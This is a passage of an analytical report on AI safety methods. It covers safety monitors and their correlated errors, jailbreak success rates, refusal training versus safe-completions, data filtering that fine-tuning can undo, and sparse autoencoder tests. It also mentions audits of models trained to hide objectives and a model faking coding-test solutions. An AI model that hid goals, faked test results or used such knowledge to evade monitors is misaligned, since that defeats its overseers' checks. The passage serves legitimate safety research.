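One experiment in *Constitutional Classifiers++* comes close to this. It tested every monitor on the same set of about 7,000 exchanges from human testing. Each monitor was set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, so all had the same limit on false alarms. This makes the comparison much better matched than the rounds of paid testing. The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching the larger filter and beating the small one. Combining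 the probe with the larger filter worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two filters, which takes more compute.

This is probably because the probe and the filters make different mistakes. The probe's ranking of the exchanges by suspiciousness agreed less with the larger filter's ranking than the two filters' rankings agreed with each other. A probe uses the guarded model's internal activations, while a separate filter uses only the text, so they plausibly pick up different signals.

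This result has some weaknesses. For each pair of monitors, the researchers chose the weights that let through the fewest attacks on the same exchanges they used to report the result, which makes every pair look better than it should. Equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger filter, so the finding probably holds. Agreement in ranking is only a rough guide to how often two monitors miss the same attack. The researchers used a fixed collection of exchanges, so no attacker was adapting to the combination being tested. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the filters did.

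### How often different models make the same mistakes

A developer without access to a model's activations might use another company's model as its second monitor, to check the same text. Most of the evidence suggests this adds less than one would hope, because different language models often fail on the same cases.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

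More recent models show the same tendency. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right between 91% and 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a dataset about safety, their accuracy averaged 71% and the correlation was 0.60. If monitors shared errors to that degree, the rows near the bottom of the table above would apply.

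Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. A common way to express it is the effective number of independent judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, assembled nine judges from seven model families and asked them how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number with that correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6.

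On one dataset, Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%. On another, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. An earlier study had reported that panels do better than single judges, but Kohli points out that the study compared panels with the average judge. A panel can beat its average member and still be a worse choice than its best member, which would also cost much less to run.

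A developer who measures overlap only between pairs of monitors may still be too optimistic about a larger group. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, ran 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model he fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a little over 2%. The count is small, but even the low end of its 95% range (3.0% to 8.1%) is above the prediction. Some problems seem to be ones that every model fails, and their number can't be worked out from pairwise figures.

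Choosing a model from a different family helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, whose parameters are public, and fitted linear probes to their activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. Differences in accuracy between individual models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

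Gorbett and colleagues also found that the errors of two probes were at least as correlated (0.28) as the errors in two models' written answers (0.25). This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that probes complement filters, because Anthropic combined one probe with one filter that reads text. Two probes can share many errors even if a probe and a text filter share few. So Anthropic's result supports combining the two methods, but is little evidence for adding a second probe.

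A weaker model can sometimes be a better addition than another strong one because its errors are different, but only if it doesn't make too many of them. In the experiments of Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote on the safety dataset from 67.3% to 71.3%. On the general dataset, though, the mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, while three leading models from different companies were right 93.3% of the time on their own.

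Different models don't always make the same errors, either. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tested language models on searching computer security logs for signs of intrusion, and most false alarms came from only one or two models. Requiring several models to agree could therefore reduce false alarms, but it could also let more intrusions through. The paper could not study missed intrusions in the same way, because a model that misses one usually leaves nothing to compare.

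Most of these experiments used exam questions or judgements about text, with nobody trying to defeat the models. Deliberate attacks might produce more overlap or less. The correlations are a reason to doubt that a second model will be independent, but a developer should test its own monitors rather than put these correlations straight into the formula.

### Other uses of the effort

Anthropic compared its four designs only with one another, not with other kinds of safeguard. The old filters came to 23.7% of running costs, so they competed with any other measure that needs a lot of computing. The final system comes to about 1%, so it competes with other measures mainly for people's time. The 2026 paper has nearly thirty authors, and outside testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system alone.

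Some of that time could have gone to investigating users who repeatedly set off the filters and fixing weaknesses as they appear. Anthropic recommended this kind of rapid response in 2025 but left it out of the public demonstration, so the results don't show how much it would have added. Similarly, showing that a protocol for using models that may be untrustworthy is safer than unguarded use does not show that it is the best use of the effort.

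Another option is to run an existing filter in more places, since improving a filter doesn't help with traffic that never passes through it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports an 11-month gap in filter coverage.

Suppose 5% of attacks arrive by an unfiltered route, and jailbreaks succeed 86% of the time there and 4.4% of the time elsewhere. Out of 1,000 attacks, 43 would succeed on the unfiltered route and about 42 on the filtered ones. Halving the filter's failure rate would stop about 21 attacks, while extending the filter to the unfiltered route would stop about 41. If the two projects took equal effort, extending the filter would be the better choice whenever the unfiltered route carried more than about 2.6% of attacks. The true share may be far below 5%, because contractors are probably much less likely than the public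 to attempt an attack.

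## Is refusal training the best way to keep a model from helping with harm?

The filters in the previous section check the text that goes into and comes out of a model. Developers also use refusal training, which teaches the model itself to turn down harmful requests. This is the usual form of safety training for chatbots, so researchers have to show that newer methods improve on it.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the two-stage version of refusal training that OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models. In the first stage, a model receives a request together with OpenAI's written policy on that kind of request, decides whether to comply or refuse, and writes an answer. A second model removes answers that break the policy. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining answers, paired with the requests but not the policy, so that it learns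 to follow the policy without seeing it in the prompt. In the second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests and a grader rewards it for complying or refusing correctly, which makes the rewarded behaviour more common.

There is little evidence on how much refusal training achieves compared with no safety training. Yuan and colleagues consider it effective against openly malicious requests, but their experiments include no model without it. Anthropic's 2025 filter research did include such a model, and ordinary harmlessness training lowered the success rate of the sampled human attacks by only about two percentage points. That probably understates the benefit, because the sampled attacks were jailbreaks designed to get past this kind of training, rather than blunt requests for bomb instructions, which a trained model normally refuses.

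### What refusals cost

Since most requests are harmless, a model that rarely refuses them by mistake can still refuse more harmless requests than harmful ones. In an invented example, 1,000 of every million requests are harmful, and a model refuses 95% of those and 0.5% of the rest. It then refuses 950 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones, so 84% of its refusals are mistakes. The developer can reduce these mistakes by making the model less cautious, but it will then comply with more harmful requests.

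The model also has to infer a user's purpose from the wording of the request, which is a poor guide. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material electrically from a distance. The first read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The second sounded slightly more suspicious, and o3 refused in one sentence. An attacker can therefore get a full answer by rewording the request, and a fireworks technician who words it badly may be refused.

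The problem is worst for dual-use questions, whose answers have both good and bad uses and which are common in biology and computer security. If 98 of every 100 people who ask a virology question are students and two intend harm, a refusal fails the students, while a full answer helps the other two. Explaining the principle without the laboratory procedure might satisfy most of the students and be of little use to the two who intend harm. A model trained only to comply or refuse doesn't have that option.

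### Training on the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's alternative, which it used in GPT-5 and which Yuan and colleagues call safe-completion training, is to train the model on whether its answer is safe. The first stage teaches the model three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal acts. Under the old policy, the model refused if the user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the response depends on whether it would make harm materially easier, so the model should answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. If the user states an intention to hurt someone, the model should still refuse, even when the information is harmless.

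In the reinforcement learning stage, one grader scores the answer's safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

An answer can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. The invented scores below show how the reward might apply to the fireworks question.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
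|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A one-sentence refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Safety standards and where to get the manufacturer's data | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, with a few borderline details | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The first three rows show why the model learns to give partial answers. The last row shows a weakness of multiplying the scores. A more useful answer can offset the penalty for a small violation, so the strength of the safety limit depends on how heavily the grader penalizes borderline content.

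To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. Both had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same data for the rest of their training, and they differed only in the type of safety training. This is much closer to a best-available comparison than a test against a model without safety training would be, because the established method gets equal resources. Each version answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times per prompt, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

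The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. On a scale from 1 to 4, its safe answers were also slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts and more than one point more helpful on malicious ones. That last gain is less impressive than it sounds, because a bare refusal scores 1 by definition and a refusal with some safety advice scores 2. A model can therefore gain a point just by refusing more politely and informatively.

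The automated grader also applied OpenAI's own policy, which the model had been rewarded for following in training. As a check, Yuan and colleagues showed answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour to outside reviewers, who used their own judgement and didn't know which model had written each answer. The table includes a second pair of models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in much more than their safety training.

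| Reviewers' judgement | Refusal training | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is safe (controlled pair) | 87% | 90% |
| Answer is the more helpful one (controlled pair) | 30% | 53% |
| Answer is safe (o3 and GPT-5 Thinking) | 85% | 90% |
| Answer is the more helpful one (o3 and GPT-5 Thinking) | 32% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, the share of answers that reviewers rated unsafe or borderline unsafe fell from 13% to 10%, and the share they rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. Failures therefore became both rarer and less severe, and the grading model's ratings showed the same drop in severity. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the two controlled versions were equally safe, and the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful. Among the unsafe answers to those prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7%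 of o3's. Some of that gap may come from GPT-5 being a better model in general.

The exception was malicious prompts about illegal acts, on which the safe-completion version was slightly less safe than the model it was compared with. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor, which is also what one would expect from a reward that tolerates small violations.

These results make a good case for replacing refusal training with safe-completions in a chatbot, though OpenAI was testing its own method on its own models. Other developers are moving in a similar direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

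### Removing the knowledge before training

Both methods leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites evidence that safety training often suppresses abilities without removing them. This is especially serious for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it (train it further on data of their choice). A few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment to the model's parameters, can undo safety training.

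In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge of biological weapons out of models from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text, and for some of them they first removed related documents from the training data. Their filter has two stages. A keyword search lets through any document with fewer than two terms from a list, which covers about 92% of the main training set. A small language model then classifies the rest to determine which documents to remove. This second stage took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, they skipped it and removed every document the keyword search had flagged.

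They measured the result with multiple-choice questions on related but less dangerous biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtering had no visible effect on general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension, although removing over 8% of the documents could have effects that don't show up on standard tests.

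This experiment compared filtering with two forms of circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful text. Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. The filtered models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as the models with circuit breaking. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

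Circuit breaking did better than filtering when the prompt contained the missing information. The filtered models could read a biology abstract and answer questions about it, so a search tool could supply what the training data had left out. Models with circuit breaking resisted this, and models with both safeguards did best overall. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the information in the prompt.

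### How durable is the filtering?

"More than ten times better" is a comparison with a weak baseline. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the same result in absolute terms. It estimates that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing, so anyone who already has suitable text could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and suggested that the main obstacle would be getting the data. The dataset they used for fine-tuning was part of a project that cost more than $200,000, and a truly dangerous one might be harder to assemble.

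For some models, the data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text and can help predict the effects of mutations. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse on viruses, but their performance on other proteins stayed almost the same. The effect grew with model size. However, fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the computing cost at most $79.

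Bigger models cost more to restore. If the cost rose in proportion to size, restoring a model a thousand times larger would cost less than $80,000, which a well-funded group could pay. But the cost rose faster than size between some of the smaller models, so the true figure could be much higher. The trend covers too few models to tell.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered training data more precisely by removing individual tokens and keeping the rest of each document. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with only about one-thirtieth of the compute.

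They also compared filtering with a leading method of unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched an unfiltered one. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the unlearned model, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues, who had also removed whole documents, reported a much larger advantage for filtering. The two studies compared filtering with different methods and used different subject areas and model sizes, so the size of the advantage seems to depend heavily on the setting.

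Filtering can also change how well refusal training works afterwards. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer who tested document filtering and refusal training separately would have missed this interaction.

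*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a newer alternative to filtering, which confines a subject to one part of the network during training so that the developer can delete that part later. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, this method resisted an attempt to restore the removed biology knowledge better than strict filtering did for the first 150 steps. Maiwald and colleagues point out that it can also produce two models from one training run, one with the sensitive knowledge for trusted users and one without it for everyone else.

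### One cut, three baselines

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. The company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a result that may or may not look like a success depending on what it is compared with.

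| Baseline | Baseline's score | Released model's score relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher |

Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By that standard the cuts succeeded, since they lowered the model's score from above DeepSeek's to below it. But the release still gave the public a far more capable hacking tool than K3. Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that increase.

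The remaining ability matters more than the 9.5-point reduction suggests, because an attacker can try more than one flaw. If the tasks were independent, the released model would solve at least one of two tasks about 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the uncut version and 56% for K3.

K3 was not an obviously safe baseline either. British and American government testers examined it in July 2026, and NIST, the US standards agency, reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, well behind the best American models' 28.5, but its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations.

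The Kimi figures are weak evidence about data filtering in general. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is K3 with much more training, so cuts to the added material could not remove what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered from the beginning. It was still useful for Moonshot to publish the score of the uncut version, because without it nobody outside the company could tell how much the cuts had achieved.

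### Which method for which model

For a hosted model, which users can reach only through the company's service, safe-completions are the best-supported form of safety training. Attackers can't retrain the model themselves, so the durability of data filtering matters less, and the company can add filters around the model and update them. Data filtering may still be worthwhile for a narrow subject with few legitimate uses. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering is strong evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability altogether. A company could use that evidence in a safety case without assuming that every jailbreak will fail.

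Data filtering is the best-supported safeguard for open-weight models, because it outlasted the alternatives in both *Deep Ignorance* and Rathi and Radford's experiments. Adding circuit breaking makes it stronger. But the best safeguard tested may still not make a release acceptably safe. If the removed data is public and restoring the ability costs $80, the developer also has to consider withholding the weights. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the most dangerous data.

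Safe-completions are the better choice for dual-use questions, since filtering the training data removes the good uses along with the bad. Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave incoherent or false answers to everyday health questions, which would be a serious problem in a medical chatbot. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by giving trusted users access to a separate database of the missing knowledge. Filtering also seems unsuited to behaviour that requires no special knowledge, such as producing abusive text. In some earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were easier to jailbreak in certain ways.

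None of these experiments compares safe-completions with data filtering. Yuan and colleagues graded conversations with a finished chatbot, while O'Brien and colleagues gave biology questions to models that had never been trained to chat. A matched comparison would start with filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model, then give one copy of each refusal training and another copy safe-completion training. Researchers would then test all four models against the same jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, with the same limit on how many harmless requests each could refuse. The extra training run would make this expensive, but O'Brien and colleagues have already released filtered and unfiltered models.

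## What happened when an interpretability method was tested against a simpler one?

Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, have compared competing methods directly, which has not yet been done for safe-completions and data filtering. In 2025, several teams tested a popular method, the sparse autoencoder, against simpler tools for the same jobs. Their papers call the simpler tools "baselines", but these tools are competing methods, so the tests are best-available comparisons.

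The method is meant to make a model's activations readable. A single neuron in a language model tends to respond to many unrelated concepts, so studying neurons one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each list of activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. It works in two steps,

z = σ(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂z + b₂,

where x is the activations at one token, z is the longer list, x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from z, and σ is a function that removes small values. The W and b terms are learned in training, which tries to minimize

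‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z).

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding x, the second penalizes using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. One autoencoder in these tests has about 131,000 entries, of which 114 are active on average. Many entries match a recognizable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers usually label an entry by showing another language model text that activates it.

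A linear probe, like the one in Anthropic's newest filters, is much simpler than a sparse autoencoder, but it must be trained on labelled examples with and without a given concept, so a safety team can only train a probe for a danger it has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples, and some researchers hoped it would eventually give them a complete list of a model's concepts, which they could search for signs of deception.

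### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether the method was useful in practice. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing it on recognizing users' harmful intent, a task they chose because they thought the method might have an advantage there. They expected a probe that uses only a few concepts to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because it should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

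The researchers used Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, and 4,046 training prompts from public collections of harmful and harmless requests. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and made others harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the request contained. Another 3,850 prompts formed an out-of-distribution set, which differs in kind from the training data. This set drew on other collections and included two jailbreaks not used to train the probes.

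The team scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) ones. A probe using only the single best autoencoder concept could not fit the training data. A probe using about twenty concepts did well on the familiar prompts but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

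The autoencoders discard information, which was part of the problem. When the team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the original ones, its out-of-distribution score fell by about 0.05, while its score on familiar prompts barely changed.

The linear probe was almost perfect, so the new method could at best have tied with it. Smith and colleagues had allowed for this and would have counted a near-tie as a good sign if the method was also different enough from the probe, much as a second monitor can be worth adding if it makes different mistakes. But the new method did clearly worse than the probe.

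The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and explore other directions, such as comparing models with one another. It speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in the method, but it didn't call the method useless and said it might return to it if someone made progress on the main problems. The decision didn't depend on one experiment, since other groups had found similar failures on other tasks, and the few successes against clear rival methods mostly came from niche or contrived settings.

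### Adding the method to a set of tools

Most practitioners already have simpler tools, so they need to know what a sparse autoencoder would add. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. In their "quiver of arrows" method, they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on each dataset, chose the one that did best on validation data, and scored it on separate test data. Then they repeated the procedure with autoencoder probes added to the candidates. The change in test score measured how much the autoencoder probes added to the existing tools.

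With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. Adding tools can lower the score because the tool that does best on the validation data may do less well on the test data. When examples were scarce or one class was rare, the procedure chose autoencoder probes for up to 40 datasets, but the average score still did not improve.

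Kantamneni and colleagues also compared the method directly with an ordinary linear probe. The method did no better on mislabelled data and often did worse on data that differed from the training set. One autoencoder concept that seemed to represent living rooms responded more to the English phrase than to the idea, with an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 when the sentences were in French.

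Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes that combine evidence from every token in a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 60 datasets, and the autoencoder probes won 19.6% of the time against ordinary probes that used only the last token. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt, that figure fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from restricting the ordinary probes to the last token.

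### Steering a model

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders for steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes so that a chosen concept appears in its answer. A developer might use this to make a model flatter users less. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets zero on any one of them gets zero overall.

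| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, concept chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, concept chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
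| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the autoencoder at steering. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the autoencoder, so a developer who chose a steering tool by its detection score could easily choose a poor one. Using examples to pick the autoencoder's concept greatly improved its detection, though only to slightly better than counting words. The improvement suggests that many of the automatic labels were poor.

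Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the labels had held back steering too. They labelled concepts by matching them to the topic tags on Stack Exchange forum posts, kept the best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each. On several forums, the autoencoder came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* but still scored below prompting.

This shows that sparse autoencoders can steer much better than *AxBench* suggested, but not that they steer as well as LoRA. The LoRA score came from the original 500 concepts, while the autoencoder was tested on new ones chosen because it represented them well. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, so they were probably easier. A matched comparison would also test LoRA on the new concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful in research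 than in products.

### Was detection a fair test?

In the online discussion of DeepMind's results, Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the test provided little evidence about sparse autoencoders in particular. He argued that even if an autoencoder split a model's activations perfectly into human concepts, a classifier limited to a few of those concepts might not generalize better than an ordinary probe. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the concepts, for example by excluding concepts irrelevant to the task. Another commenter pointed out that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for anyone with clean examples of what they want to detect.

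One of the DeepMind researchers replied that safety teams need to detect harmful intent, so doing worse at that task counts against the method whatever the reason. This is a good argument for choosing a different detector, but a weaker one for giving up a method whose main attraction is that it needs no examples.

A sparse autoencoder had also helped to clean the data that the winning probe learned from. One of the autoencoder concepts that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was a question mark. The team then noticed that only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could score well without learning anything about harm. They removed such differences before training any of the probes. But simpler tools might have found the same flaws. Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder to discover that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and human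 ones with a space. They later looked at which words in a large text collection most activated an ordinary probe, and found that these pointed to punctuation too.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish more broadly between working with known concepts and discovering new ones. Detection and steering start with a concept that someone has already named, and many good tools exist for that. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to name, such as what makes readers click on a headline. An unreliable tool is also less of a problem in discovery. If an autoencoder suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, a researcher can check by labeling the headlines directly, whereas a mistake by a deployed detector may let an attack through.

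Marks thinks discovery accounts for only about a third of interpretability's expected value. He expects more of it to come from cases where the problem is known but no data isolates it. For example, it may be hard to collect examples that distinguish a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its user believes. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

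### Looking for what nobody expected

Interpretability methods used for discovery also have strong alternatives, because a language model can read a large set of texts and suggest what is unusual about it. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found differences between sets of model answers by counting how often each autoencoder concept appeared in each set. For instance, they found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. Their method found larger differences than two procedures based on language models, which cost two to eight times as much.

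A better baseline removed much of that advantage. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved the language-model procedure and compared it with an adapted version of Jiang and colleagues' method on three pairs of models. The two methods were about equally accurate and produced about equally interesting findings, but they described the same changes differently. When a new version of Gemini began to use more tables, the language-model method reported more tables, while the autoencoder method reported more of the vertical bars and hyphens that form them.

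Kempf and colleagues also criticize the measure that Jiang and colleagues used, the difference in how often a trait appears. By that measure, a trait that appears in 5% of comparisons and always identifies the right model scores 5 points, the same as a trait that appears in every comparison and is right only 52.5% of the time. The lower cost of sparse autoencoders may still be a good reason to use them, especially for comparing many models, because the same counts can be reused in every comparison.

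Audits for hidden behaviour are closer to what safety teams need. In an earlier exercise that Marks helped run, three of four human teams uncovered a model's hidden objective. Marks says searching the training data by meaning proved competitive with sparse autoencoders, which had first seemed the best tool for this.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied texts for the tested model to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

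Sparse autoencoders did help in one case, on models that were secretly sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. That is an impressive improvement over the baseline, but three other tools raised the number to 14 or 15, so an auditor with time to set up only one tool should have chosen one of those.

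This evidence comes from models with implanted behaviours, which may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. The investigator also sometimes failed to use good clues, so a more capable investigator might get more from the same tool. In one case, the autoencoder pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator didn't work out that the model was faking solutions to coding tests.

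### How long to support a method that is behind

A research method doesn't have to beat its rivals today to deserve support, because the decision is about what further work will achieve. Let p be the chance that a method eventually becomes transformative, V its value if it does, and A the value of the best other use of the same researchers' time. If we ignore smaller benefits, the method deserves the effort when

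p × V > A.

Suppose the research would be worth 100 if it succeeded (V), the alternative is worth 10 (A), and the research's chance of success (p) starts at 20%. The expected value of the research is 20, twice that of the alternative, even though the research will probably fail. A rule that new methods must beat simpler tools before they get any support would exclude this research.

Test results should then change p. Say a method that will become transformative has a 50% chance of failing an early test against a strong rival, and any other method has a 90% chance. After one failure, p falls to

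(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 12%.

That is still above the 10% needed to justify the research. After a second independent failure, p is about 7%, and the researchers should switch to the alternative. These numbers are invented, but DeepMind's team reasoned similarly. It found the lack of good results across many tasks worrying, though it didn't think any one negative result was decisive.

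The 2025 failures were not fully independent, however. DeepMind's test, *AxBench* and most of Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments used the same family of autoencoders, which DeepMind trained on Gemma models. If a second failure only repeats the first, p stays at 12%. Kantamneni and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their main experiments on a Llama model with different autoencoders.

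There is more reason to keep supporting a method that is far behind a simpler one but catching up quickly than one that is slightly behind and not catching up. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs were slightly better for probing, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

A method can deserve some research even when too many people are working on it, because the first few researchers may learn a great deal while the hundredth would achieve more elsewhere. DeepMind could therefore reduce its own work and still encourage others to study why sparse autoencoders fail. It also takes an auditor little effort to try an autoencoder that someone has already trained and labelled, even if training one for a new model would not be worthwhile.

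Simpler tools may also stop working as models change. On the models in *AuditBench* that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Early research on many approaches is easier to justify where there is no strong rival yet, but support shouldn't be open-ended. A method might deserve a small share of effort if it shows more structure than chance would produce, and a larger share if it comes close to a well-tuned rival on a task chosen in advance or finds something the rival misses. To keep a large share of a whole field's effort for years, it should win such comparisons repeatedly with similar resources. For sparse autoencoders, a good next test would be whether they can find hidden behaviours in those hardest models that the best prompting tools miss.

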